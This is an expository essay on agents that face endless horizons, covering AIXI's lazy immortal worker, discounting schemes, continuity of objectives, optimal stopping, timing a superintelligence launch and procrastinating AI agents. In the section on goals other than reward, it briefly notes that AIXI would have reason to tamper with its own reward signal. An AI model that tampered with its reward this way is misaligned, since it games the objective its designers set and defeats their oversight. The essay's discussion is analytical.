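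## An immortal learning agent that never collects its reward

The investor and the charity's trustees know how fast their money grows, but a learning agent first has to discover what its actions lead to. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal learning agent, AIXI, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

AIXI acts in cycles, which we can think of as days. Each day it chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Environments that fit the agent's observations badly lose weight as the days pass. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected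 total reward from the current day to some last day m, averaged over all these environments. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent earns more on average under the same weights, though AIXI doesn't earn the most in every environment. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can calculate what it would do.

The last day m is the agent's horizon, and the theory doesn't determine it. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls the choice of m the model's "only significant arbitrariness". He gives an example in which removing the last day to avoid this choice goes badly wrong.

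### A worker who never takes a holiday

Suppose an agent earns s² days of paid holiday by working s days in a row. Each day of work gives a reward of 0 and each day of holiday gives 1. An agent that lives for 110 days does best by working for the first 10 and taking the other 100 off, for a total reward of 100. Splitting the work into shorter runs gives less. Working for 9 days, taking 81 off, working for 4 more and taking 16 off also fills 110 days, but the total is only 97. Alternating two days of work with four of holiday gives 72.

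In general, the best plan for a lifetime of s + s² days is to work for the first s of them:

| Lifetime in days | Days of work before the holiday | Total reward | Share of life on holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 90.9% |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 99.0% |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

A longer-lived agent spends more of its life on holiday but waits longer for the holiday to start. If the lifetime is at least 10,100 days, there is an optimal plan in which the agent is still working on day 100. The same holds for any other day if the lifetime is long enough.

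Hutter defines an agent with an infinite horizon as one that chooses, each day, an action that is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes. Such an action always exists when there are finitely many to choose from, because at least one of them must be best for infinitely many lifetimes. In Hutter's example, headed "Immortal agents are lazy", that action is to work every day, so the worker never takes a holiday and its total reward is 0.

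Unlike the owner of the wine, the worker has good plans available. For example, alternating two days of work with four of holiday forever earns an infinite total reward. But the best plans for longer and longer lifetimes converge on the worst plan, as they do for the button. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives the button itself as a second version of the problem, with a single reward of (k − 1)/k for first acting on day k.

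The worker postpones its holiday forever even if it knows the holiday rule from the start and correctly calculates the best plan for every lifetime. Knowledge would help in another of Hutter's examples, where the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where it earns 1 every day, or to hell, where it earns 0 forever. The agent can't tell beforehand which action leads where, but if it knew its environment, it would always choose heaven. In the worker's position, AIXI would try both actions for a while, come to give most of its weight to the simple rule that fits its experience, and then postpone the holiday forever too. Hutter writes that AIXI "(probably) fails".

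He also points out that the environment is unusual, because today's reward can depend on work done arbitrarily long ago. He conjectures, without proving it, that an infinite horizon leads to correct behaviour when the present depends less on the distant past.

### Choosing a horizon

If designers know how long an agent will run, they can use that lifetime as the horizon. But they rarely know it, because people tend to keep an agent running as long as its work is good.

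Geometric discounting, which uses the same discount factor for every day of delay, suits an agent that has the same chance of surviving each day. The discounted total is always finite, but the factor introduces a time scale. A factor of 0.99 corresponds to an average lifetime of 100 days, and 0.999 to 1,000 days. Among workers that repeat the same cycle forever, the best one at 0.99 works for 11 days and takes 121 off, while the best at 0.999 works for 35 days and takes 1,225 off. As the factor approaches 1, the best worker's runs of work lengthen without limit and the original problem returns.

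No single factor suits every task. Hutter measures an agent's foresight by its effective horizon, the number of days after which only half of the remaining weight is left. An effective horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Other ways of weighting the days make the effective horizon change with the agent's age:

| Discounting | Weight of day k | Effective horizon on day 10 | Effective horizon on day 1,000 |
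|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 10,000 days | 1, then 0 after the last day | about 5,000 days | about 4,500 days |
| Geometric, with a factor of 0.95 | 0.95ᵏ | 14 days | 14 days |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 10 days | 1,000 days |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | roughly 100 days | roughly 1,000,000 days |

With quadratic discounting, the weights from day k onwards add up to 1/k. Half of that total comes from day 2k onwards, so the agent looks about as far ahead as it has already lived. Hutter finds this appealing because people of age k seldom plan more than k years ahead.

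Under this scheme, an agent becomes more patient as it ages. An agent that has the button from its first day presses it on day 2, since 0.5 × 1/6 is more than 0.667 × 1/12. If the same button appears only after the agent has lived for 1,000 days, the agent waits until the button's 23rd day to press it.

Quadratic discounting sets how far ahead an agent looks as a ratio of its age, so nobody has to pick a number of days. But nothing in the theory explains why that ratio should be one rather than a tenth or ten. Hutter thinks the scheme might serve every practical need but is uncomfortable with limiting foresight from the outset. The weights must also stay attached to particular dates. If designers give the agent a cutoff that moves as it ages, it may keep changing its plans, and Hutter warns in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002)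 that a cutoff of k² on day k can lead to very poor performance.

Hutter prefers what he calls the universal discount. It gives day k a weight of 2 to the power −K(k), where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number k. Some enormous numbers have very short programs, so some extremely distant days keep a noticeable weight, and the effective horizon grows faster than any function a computer could calculate. The weights still have a finite sum. Designers who want a less patient agent can make later rewards smaller. The remaining arbitrary choice is the programming language, which affects the length of the shortest program. The weights are also uneven. Day 1,000,000 counts for more than most days around it because a round number takes less code to print.

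A designer could also drop the weights and maximise the average reward per day over the endless future. The worker's average then approaches 1, the highest possible, if it works for one day, then two, then three and so on, taking all the holiday it earns after each run. But an agent that works for a million days without a break before starting this plan has the same average, because no finite stretch of days affects the average. With the button, a single reward averages 0 over endless days, so by this measure pressing on day 1,000 is no better than never pressing.

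Some streams of reward have no long-run average. If an agent earns 1 for one day, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, its average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. One refinement compares plans with equal averages by the difference between their running totals, but in general environments this difference may never settle either.

Hutter leaves open how much the choice of horizon matters. It may hardly matter as long as the horizon is very large and easy to describe, or it may turn out to be a central issue for planning in any AI system. For a large horizon that is easy to describe, he suggests 2 to the power 2¹⁶, a number with almost 20,000 digits. A horizon of that size is little better for the worker than an infinite one, because the number of days before its first holiday has almost 10,000 digits.

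Newer work on such agents still relies on a horizon. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives AIXI a finite lifetime and mentions discounting as the way to handle an infinite one. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results to discount weights that fall faster than a geometric sequence, which keeps the effective horizon below a fixed limit however old the agent gets.

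### Goals other than reward

AIXI maximises a reward signal, so it would have reason to tamper with that signal if it could. The forum post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) makes this objection and discusses an earlier proposal to replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over the agent's entire history of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter develop the idea rigorously and prove that such agents have an optimal policy if the utility function is continuous.

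Discounted reward meets this condition. If daily rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the days after day 459 carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight. Two histories that agree up to day 459 therefore differ in value by less than 1 per cent of the maximum. The same reasoning works for any discount weights with a finite sum, including the quadratic and universal ones.

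Some of the programs AIXI considers eventually stop producing observations, which researchers often interpret as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter therefore let the utility function assign values to histories that end as well as to endless ones. For the function to be continuous, a history that ends very late must also be worth almost as much as the endless history it was following. They also suggest another interpretation, in which the agent has no idea what comes next and values an interrupted history by its worst possible continuation.

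The condition excludes many objectives that are easy to state:

| Objective | Is it continuous? | Does a best policy always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Undiscounted total reward | No | No |
| Long-run average reward | No | No |
| Succeed at some point, however late | No | No |
| Never cause an accident | No | Yes |

The last two objectives differ for an agent that can face any environment. Suppose the agent gets one attempt at a task, and an attempt on day t succeeds with probability 1 − 1/t. If it only wants to succeed at some point, it has no best day to try, as with the button. If it instead wants never to cause an accident, late events can only lower a history's value from 1 to 0, so any jump in value at infinity is upward and doesn't rule out an optimal policy. An agent meant for all environments therefore needs continuity for objectives about eventually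 achieving something, but not for objectives about avoiding something forever.

Even if an objective has a best policy, it may not be a good objective. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth doubts that it is easy to write down a utility function for AIXI that is both safe and useful.

Another approach keeps the undiscounted total and restricts the environments instead. Lattimore and Hutter assume that, under every policy, the reward still to come fades to zero over time, and state that an optimal policy then exists. Any preference for early rewards can come from the environment, so nobody has to choose a discount factor. But the reward still to come must fade at a common rate for all policies. The undiscounted button meets the assumption for each policy separately, because nothing is left to collect after a press and an agent that never presses collects nothing.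 There is still no best day to press, because for any date, however late, some policy has almost its entire reward still to come.

Continuity also matters for learning. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that, in environments with finitely many states, continuity is enough for an algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of trials that can be calculated in advance. Continuity lets the algorithm treat the problem as if it ended on some late day.

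Without continuity, such a guarantee can be impossible. Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms and stay there, pulling a lever as often as it likes. In one room the lever has a tiny chance of working at each pull, and in the other it never works. If the objective is for the lever to work eventually, the agent is guaranteed to succeed in the first room if it keeps pulling. But however many practice runs the agent gets, the chance could be so small that the lever works in none of them.

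### Undiscounted rewards in practice

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, often don't discount later rewards. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) studies this case, assuming finitely many states, finitely many actions and a finite expected total reward under every policy. The last assumption holds for language models that get a single reward at the end of an answer. Under these assumptions, an optimal policy always exists. The button that pays 1 − 1/t doesn't meet them, because its payoff depends on the date and so it needs infinitely many states.

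Even so, an agent can put off its reward forever, as it can with a button that pays 1 whichever day it is pressed, with no discounting. In one of Lee and Ryu's examples, an agent can stay where it is, which pays nothing, or move on and collect 1. Both actions have an optimal value of 1, so an agent that chooses by these values alone may never move on. Learning the values more accurately doesn't help, because they are already correct.

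Lee and Ryu avoid this by considering only policies that give every action some positive probability, as language models normally do. If the agent moves on with at least 1 per cent probability at each step, it collects its reward after at most 100 steps on average. When no reward is negative, such policies can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. When rewards can be negative, restricting the policies this way may lower the total reward. In another part of the same example, the best choice is to stay put forever for a total of 0, while the other action leads to a loss of 1. Any policy that gives the other action a positive probability, however small, will eventually take it and end up with −1.

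Control engineers often count costs instead of rewards. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that when the goal is to bring a system to a target and keep it there, the cost is usually positive until the system reaches the target and zero from then on. Every moment of delay therefore adds to the total cost, as it does for Ramsey's community. The textbook adds that when a problem of this type has no end, further assumptions are still needed to guarantee that an optimal way of controlling the system exists.

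For tasks that end, discounting and not discounting can lead to the same plan. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that each finite task has a critical discount factor below 1. Any policy that is optimal for every factor from there up to 1 is also optimal without discounting. If the button's last day is day 100, the critical factor is 1 − 1/99², or about 0.9999, and pressing on day 100 is best whenever the discount factor is above that. If the last day is day 1,000, the critical factor is 1 − 1/999², or about 0.999999. The critical factor approaches 1 as the last day gets later, so no discount factor below 1 is close enough to 1 for the endless button.

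An agent can also lack a best plan when it has only finitely many states and actions. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies agents so patient that they give no weight to any finite number of days. Such an agent needs a rule for combining an endless stream of expected rewards into one number, such as the long-run average when it exists. Earlier work by Abraham Neyman implies that an optimal strategy exists if the rule satisfies the time value of money principle, which means roughly that getting a reward sooner is never worse. Flesch and colleagues construct a rule that violates this principle and a decision problem in which an agent using that rule has no optimal strategy, even if it can randomize its actions.

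## A growing prize that may be lost

In most of the problems so far, the prize is safe while the agent waits. If the prize can disappear, the risk of losing it is often enough to make one moment the best time to act. *An optimal stopping paradox*, a forum post, describes a company whose value grows by a constant amount each year but which may fail at any time. The owner chooses when to sell and gets nothing if the company fails first.

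Suppose the company starts out worthless, is worth b × t after t years, and has a constant hazard rate a. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time of losing the opportunity. At a rate of 0.1 a year, a surviving company has roughly a 10 per cent chance of failing in the next year. Its chance of surviving for t years is e^(−at), where e is about 2.718, so a plan to sell after t years has an expected value of b × t × e^(−at). If b is £1 million a year and a is 0.1, the figures are:

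| Planned sale | Price if the company survives | Chance of survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | £1m | 90.5% | £0.90m |
| Year 5 | £5m | 60.7% | £3.03m |
| Year 10 | £10m | 36.8% | £3.68m |
| Year 20 | £20m | 13.5% | £2.71m |
| Year 50 | £50m | 0.7% | £0.34m |

The expected value changes at a rate of b × e^(−at) × (1 − at), which is positive before t = 1/a and negative afterwards. The best time to sell is therefore 1/a, or 10 years in this example. It doesn't depend on b, because doubling b doubles the expected value of selling at any date. As the sale date gets later, the expected value approaches zero, which is also the value of never selling, so this problem has the continuity at infinity that the button lacked.

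### Why the choice changes as the company grows

The post argues that a rational owner would never sell. At every moment, the owner of a surviving company faces the same yearly growth and hazard rate, so if waiting is right at the start, it seems to be right forever. But an owner who waits forever gets nothing. The post rejects six replies, including discounting, a finite lifetime, and sticking to the original date even if selling then looks irrational.

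The argument overlooks that, by waiting, the owner risks all the value the company has already accumulated. Another year always adds £1 million if the company survives. After 5 years, the owner risks £5 million to gain that £1 million, and the expected loss is about £0.5 million. After 10 years, the expected loss is about £1 million, which cancels the gain. After 20 years, it is about twice the gain.

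The owner can therefore recalculate at any time without changing the planned sale date. After 4 years, the best plan is to wait another 6. Someone who has just bought a company worth £4 million with the same prospects should also wait 6 years, while someone who buys one worth £10 million or more should resell it at once. Because the plan is time consistent, the owner doesn't need to bind anyone to it.

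Discounting by 5 per cent a year has the same effect as adding 0.05 to the hazard rate, and it moves the best time to sell from year 10 to about year 6.7. The post rejects discounting on the grounds that waiting brings extra reward and selling brings none, but selling secures the whole accumulated value. The post also claims that an owner with a finite lifetime would wait until the end, which is true only if the lifetime is shorter than 10 years, since a longer lifetime doesn't change the best time to sell.

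*Optimal Stopping and Applications* credits a step-by-step version of the problem to Haggstrom's work of 1966. A burglar keeps the proceeds of every burglary until an arrest wipes out the entire fortune. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of the same textbook, proves that the burglar should retire once the fortune reaches a threshold. If each burglary has a 90 per cent chance of success and a success brings in £1,000 on average, the threshold is £9,000. At that point, one more burglary offers a 90 per cent chance of having £10,000 on average, which is worth exactly the £9,000 the burglar already has.

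This rule compares stopping now with taking one more step and then stopping. It works for the burglar because the fortune shrinks only through arrest, so once retiring now is better than attempting one more burglary, it always will be. For the undiscounted button, waiting one more day is always better than stopping now. The chapter calls the rule "the worst of all stopping rules" when taking one more step is always better and an agent that never stops gets nothing.

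### Growth rate against hazard rate

The same reasoning applies to any growing prize. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the prize's growth rate, as a proportion of its current size, is higher than the hazard rate, because the whole prize is at risk during the wait. After t years, the company's growth rate is 1/t, which falls from 100 per cent a year at year 1 to 10 per cent a year at year 10.

If the prize grows exponentially at a rate g, its growth rate never falls. The expected value of a sale after t years is then the starting value times e^((g − a)t), and the answer depends only on which rate is higher:

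| Value after t years | Growth rate | Best time to sell |
|---|---|---|
| b × t | 1/t | 1/a |
| b × t³ | 3/t | 3/a |
| Exponential, with g below a | g | At once |
| Exponential, with g equal to a | g | Any time is as good |
| Exponential, with g above a | g | None |

With exponential growth, the choice looks the same at every moment, as the post claimed for the company. Suppose g is 0.12 and a is 0.1. The expected value then grows by about 2 per cent for each year of planned delay. A plan to sell after 100 years has an expected value of about 7.4 times the starting value, although the company has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving that long. Every later date has a higher expected value, but never selling is worth nothing. When the two rates are equal, every date has the same expected value, as with the undiscounted button that always pays 1.

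There may also be no best time to act if the risk fades as the prize ages. Suppose the company's value grows by the same amount each year but its hazard rate after t years is 0.5/t, always half its percentage growth rate. Between year 1 and year 100, the chance of survival falls by a factor of 10 while the company's value rises by a factor of 100, so the expected value of the sale rises tenfold. The expected value keeps rising with time, so there is no best time to sell, even though the company is certain to fail eventually.

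In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) apply the comparison between growth and hazard to two firms developing a risky technology. Each firm's profits grow as its technology advances, but until both firms stop, a disaster may wipe out all profits for good. Once one firm has stopped, the other should stop when the proportional growth of its profits no longer exceeds the hazard rate. While both are active, each firm's best stopping time depends on when the other will stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, development always ends by the point at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology stayed frozen. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both may keep developing until disaster strikes, even though each would prefer that they both stop.

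### Triple or nothing

Repeated bets can have the same structure as a fast-growing company. Suppose an agent may flip a fair coin as often as it likes. Each head triples its stake, while a tail wipes it out and ends the game. Each planned flip multiplies the expected payoff by 1.5, so planning one more is always better.

A plan to flip ten times and then stop has an expected payoff of about 58 times the stake. The agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending up with 59,049 times the stake and otherwise gets nothing. Planning 20 flips raises the expected payoff to about 3,325 times the stake but cuts the chance of ending up with anything to less than one in a million.

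An agent that keeps flipping the coin loses its stake for good, after two flips on average, whereas one that keeps putting off pressing the button can still press it tomorrow.

If the agent can flip at most ten times, the best plan is to flip all ten times. Mild discounting doesn't create a best plan, because with a discount factor of 0.99 per flip, each extra flip still multiplies the expected payoff by 1.485. Not flipping at all is best only if the factor is below two-thirds.

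These figures assume that the agent's utility is proportional to its winnings. If utility is instead the square root of the winnings, the first flip gives a 50 per cent chance of a utility of about 1.73, for an expected utility of 0.87. Keeping the stake gives a utility of 1, so the agent should not flip. If utility is proportional to winnings but stops rising at 81 times the stake, the agent should stop after four heads.

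### A discounted button

The button that Wyeth and Hutter describe has no best day because its reward of 1 − 1/t doesn't lose value with delay. Suppose we discount the reward by a factor d per day. Waiting from day t to day t + 1 raises the reward from (t − 1)/t to t/(t + 1) but multiplies its value by d. Waiting is therefore better if

d × t/(t + 1) > (t − 1)/t.

Multiplying both sides by t(t + 1) and rearranging gives t² < 1/(1 − d). The agent should press on the first day t for which t² is greater than 1/(1 − d). If t² equals 1/(1 − d) on some day, that day and the next tie for best.

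| Discount factor per day | 1/(1 − d) | Best day | Reward on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 32 | 0.969 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 317 | 0.997 |

The button is the same in every row, so the discount factor sets the date, not the goal. If the factor describes a real risk, such as a 10 per cent chance each day that the button breaks, then day 4 is the right answer. But if designers add a factor of 0.9 only to ensure that a best day exists, they have in effect chosen day 4 themselves. A factor of 0.999 would have given day 32, and someone who doesn't mind delay would prefer day 33 to either. The same is true of Hutter's other ways of weighting future days.

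For a best day to exist, discounting must also outpace the growth of the reward. If pressing the button on day t gives a reward of t, a daily discount factor of 0.9 makes days 9 and 10 tie for best. If the reward is 2ᵗ, each day of delay multiplies the discounted reward by 1.8, so there is still no best day.

A more patient agent presses the discounted button later. Quah and Strulovici (2013), in *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, prove that this holds for a wide range of stopping problems, even with random payoffs, as long as the payment on stopping is never negative. They credit Amartya Sen with showing that the result can reverse when stopping costs something. Suppose a mine loses £3 million a year and closing it costs £100 million. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, delaying closure for a year saves about £2 million, which is less than the mine loses, so the owner should close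 it now. At 5 per cent, the delay saves about £5 million, so the less patient owner should never close it, whereas never pressing the button is not the best choice.

Restrictions on when an agent can stop may also reverse the result. Suppose a project earns £1 million in its first year and loses £1.05 million in its second, and the owner must either complete both years or never start. An owner who doesn't discount should refuse, while one who discounts the second year by 10 per cent should accept and would therefore stop later.

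### Waiting for a safer launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models when to launch AI that could greatly extend human life but might also kill everyone. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 after a successful launch. Under these assumptions, launching immediately gives people a higher life expectancy than never launching if the risk of killing everyone is below about 97 per cent.

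Comparing growth with hazard gives a rough idea of how long to wait. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a hazard rate of 2.5 per cent a year. Suppose a launch today has a 50 per cent chance of success and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. In the first year, the chance of success rises from 50 to 55 per cent, a growth rate of 10 per cent, so waiting is worthwhile. After about nine years, the chance is 81 per cent and its growth rate has fallen to about the hazard rate of 2.5 per cent a year, so it is time to launch.

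Bostrom's calculations usually give a best delay of less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. If the risk is extreme and hardly falls, the best choice is never to launch. Discounting makes the best date later in the basic model, because it takes much more value from the centuries of life that a successful launch would add than from the years that people might lose soon. If life after a launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can make the best date earlier.

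Mortality limits the delay because Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. Future generations don't lose their chance of a good life when people alive today die. In 2003, he argued that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced the risk of extinction.

### Deadlines and shared work

A deadline affects when to take a growing prize only if it arrives while waiting is still worthwhile. If the company's owner must sell by year 6, selling in year 6 is best, but a deadline in year 30 changes nothing. With the triple-or-nothing coin, the agent should always use every flip it has.

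With random offers, an approaching deadline makes an agent less demanding. *Knowing When to Stop* (Hill, 2009) describes a game in which a player rolls a die up to five times and can stop after any roll to collect the number showing. The last roll is worth 3.5 on average, so with two rolls left the player should stop if the first is 4 or more. That makes a two-roll game worth 4.25 on average, so with three rolls left the player should stop only if the first is a 5 or a 6. Continuing backwards gives the best rule for all five rolls, which wins just over 5.1 on average.

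Without a deadline, a best rule may exist but be hard to find. Hill's example is the coin-tossing game that pays the proportion of heads so far. Early on, the player should stop as soon as heads lead by one. Later, the player should wait for a lead of two, then three, and so on. In 2009, nobody knew every point at which the required lead changes.

An agent may also wait for a deadline because someone else might do the work first. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* (Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, 2025) studies "labour games", in which several agents must complete a number of units of work within a time limit. At each step, every agent either idles or does a unit of work and incurs a penalty for it. If the work is unfinished at the end, every agent incurs a larger penalty.

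An agent working alone has no reason to prefer one step over another, as long as it finishes in time. If others might help, it should wait, because every unit of work that someone else does is one less for it to do. Suppose the job takes 5 units and the limit is 20 steps. The agent idles for 15 steps and works for the last 5. If another agent does 2 units while it waits, the first agent idles until only 3 steps are left. Schiavone and colleagues prove that such agents finish at the last possible step, however long the limit.

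The agents also start work only if they would rather do the whole job alone than take the penalty. An agent that considers the penalty as bad as doing 4 units of work won't start a 5-unit job, because nobody has yet shown that they will help. Doing the first unit signals a commitment to finish, but agents unwilling to do the whole job alone never send that signal.

Schiavone and colleagues tested this with four agents trained by reinforcement learning, two of which could do the whole job alone. Over thousands of games, the agents learned to finish close to the time limit. The two more capable agents each did about half the work, and the others did very little. When the researchers cut the effort needed for each agent's first unit of work by 90 per cent, the less capable agents did more. In theory, this remedy gets more agents to work, but they still finish at the last step.

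The paper concludes that without a hard deadline, agents would put off the work forever. In the model as defined, agents are penalized only at the deadline, so if the deadline never comes, idling forever brings no penalty and is the best choice. The designers would have to change the rewards to get the work done.

An agent rewarded for completion whenever it happens may still have no best time to start, like the player in the earlier game of swapping two items. This can happen when another agent will probably, but not certainly, do the work eventually. A small fixed penalty for each step of delay would create a best time, because after a long enough wait, the chance of help in the next step is too small to justify another penalty.

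## A series of good deals that ends in ruin

The owner of the company that may fail can reconsider every morning and still sell on the planned date. But when no option is best, deciding again at every step can be disastrous. An agent that chooses once at least gets the option it picked, while one that accepts every improvement it is offered may end up worse off than if it had accepted none.

In "Trumped", a puzzle by Arntzenius and colleagues, Donald has just arrived in Purgatory, where he is due to stay forever. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends tomorrow in Hell, after which he would return to Purgatory. A day in Heaven is as pleasant as a day in Hell is unpleasant, so Donald accepts. The next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell, with all four days in Heaven to follow. If Donald stops after n deals, he spends n days in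 Hell and then 2n in Heaven. Each further deal leaves him better off by one good day, so he accepts them all. He therefore spends eternity in Hell and never gets his days in Heaven.

Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, retells a variant in which St Peter lets a new arrival choose any number of days in Heaven. For each day chosen, the new arrival has to make one tick in an endless notebook while in Hell.

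### What Donald overlooks

Donald judges each deal as if it were the last. But a day in Hell gets him two days in Heaven only if he eventually stops accepting deals, so the value of today's deal depends on which later deals he will accept. Suppose one refusal ends the offers and God already owes him 20 days in Heaven. If Donald knows he would accept every later deal, he should refuse this one and take the 20 days. Arntzenius and colleagues don't say which deals he should accept in general, because that depends on details they leave open, such as whether God comes back after a refusal.

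Donald makes the same mistake in their "Rouble trouble". For a fee of a million dollars, the Bank of Russia gives him ten numbered roubles at 12:00, on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered one he holds. It repeats the offer at 12:30, 12:45 and so on, halving the interval each time. Each offer adds nine roubles to his pile, but he burns rouble 1 at the first, rouble 2 at the second and so on, so by one o'clock he has burned every rouble he received. If he is going to accept infinitely many later offers, he will end up with nothing whether or not he accepts the first.

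### An apple in infinitely many pieces

In "Satan's Apple", also by Arntzenius and colleagues, the agent, Eve, does consider her later choices and still comes to ruin. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and she may take whichever she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden, although she keeps the pieces. She cares more about staying in the Garden than about any amount of apple.

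*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) assigns utilities to Eve's choices. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, and each piece's utility equals its size. Expulsion has a utility of −10. Taking only the first n pieces gives a total of 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows, while taking every piece gives 1 − 10, or −9. Satan offers the first piece after a minute and the second 30 seconds later, and he keeps halving the wait. The offers are over within two minutes, so Eve, unlike the owner of the wine, reaches a moment when it is too late to stop.

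Suppose the other pieces that Eve takes have a total size of x. Her utility is then:

| Other pieces Eve takes | If she takes piece 1 | If she refuses piece 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | x + 1/2 | x |
| Infinitely many | x + 1/2 − 10 | x − 10 |

Taking piece 1 is better by 1/2 in both rows. One option dominates another if it does better whatever else happens, so taking piece 1 dominates refusing it. The two rows cover everything Eve might do later, so she isn't overlooking her future choices as Donald did. Taking any other piece also dominates refusing it, though the gain is smaller. If Eve chooses the dominant option each time, she takes the whole apple and loses the Garden.

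### Choosing all the pieces at once

Suppose Eve has to give Satan a complete list of the pieces she wants. Satan argues that the list must include piece 1, because taking it dominates refusing it, and that it must include every other piece for the same reason.

This argument would work if there were finitely many pieces. Arntzenius and colleagues compare it to choosing an outfit for a party when one pair of green trousers goes better with everything else in the wardrobe than any other pair does. With finitely many outfits, at least one is best, and any best outfit must include the green trousers, because swapping them in would improve any outfit without them. But Eve has no best list, because any finite list gets better if she adds a piece, and any infinite list is worse than an empty one. Adding piece 1 improves every list that lacks it, but that doesn't mean she must choose a list that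 includes it.

Adding pieces one at a time raises the value of the list from 0 to 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on towards 1, but the limit of these lists is worth −9. Because continuity at infinity fails, an endless series of improvements can lead to something worse than the starting point.

Comparing complete plans, instead of holding the other choices fixed, can still lead Eve to ruin. Rubio credits *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (Bartha, Barker and Hájek, 2014) with showing this for a cautious rule that forbids an act only if some plan without it is better than every plan with it. Every plan that refuses piece 3 is worth less than 7/8, while taking only the first four pieces is worth 15/16. The rule therefore forbids refusing piece 3, and it forbids refusing any other piece for the same reason.

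Rubio proposes some weaker rules, including one against choosing the worst option. That rule doesn't exclude any list here, because no list is the worst. Taking every piece from the eleventh onwards is worth about −9.999, and starting later is worse. If God expels Eve only for taking the whole apple, then taking it all is the worst option and the rule forbids it, but Eve still has to decide how many pieces to take.

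In *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, Pruss (2022) suggests conditions under which an agent should simply maximise utility at each step. The agent must have finitely many options at each step, the events that settle one choice must be independent of those that settle all the others, and the overall outcome must be the sum of the outcomes of the individual choices. Satan's Apple doesn't meet the last condition, because the harm of expulsion can't be assigned to any particular piece. Pruss gives a counterexample to the principle, involving unbounded utility, and admits that the principle may seem ad hoc.

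### Deciding piece by piece

If Satan offers the pieces one at a time and Eve can bind herself at the start, she is again choosing a complete list. She can commit, for example, to taking the first million pieces and no others. Many commitments are very good, although none is best.

If she can't bind herself, whether she should take piece 1 depends on how she thinks that choice will affect her later ones. If she is sure that taking it would lead her to take every other piece, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But if she is sure that her choice won't affect the later ones, she should take it, because she gets more apple and nothing else changes. If she believes this at every piece, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude, then to be rational she must take every piece and so lose the Garden.

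Making a resolution doesn't help. Eve can decide at the start to stop after a million pieces, but when Satan offers the next one, she can still take it, and taking it is still better than refusing.

Arntzenius and colleagues try to make this conclusion easier to accept by having infinitely many advisers, in separate cubicles, decide for Eve. Each decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 can't influence the others. If only finitely many say yes, a yes from adviser 37 gets Eve more apple at no risk. If infinitely many say yes, God will expel her whatever adviser 37 says, so she may as well have the extra piece. The same reasoning applies to every adviser, so they all say yes.

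On this view, such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Binding is a familiar remedy for people who expect their preferences to change, as Ulysses did before he sailed past the Sirens. Eve needs to bind herself even though her preferences stay the same.

Meacham notes that binding can mean either an extra option that settles all of Eve's later choices at once or the willpower to carry out a plan. Willpower alone doesn't help an agent that always follows standard decision theory. The theory requires Eve to take piece 1,000,001, so she stops following it if she uses her willpower to refuse the piece.

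### Why the commitment must be almost perfect

In a footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with pointing out how reliable a commitment has to be. Suppose Eve commits to refusing every piece but has an independent 1 in 10 million chance of taking each one anyway. She has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through the next 10 million pieces without a lapse, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through the next 100 million. However often she has lapsed, she is certain to lapse again, so with probability 1 she takes infinitely many pieces and God expels her.

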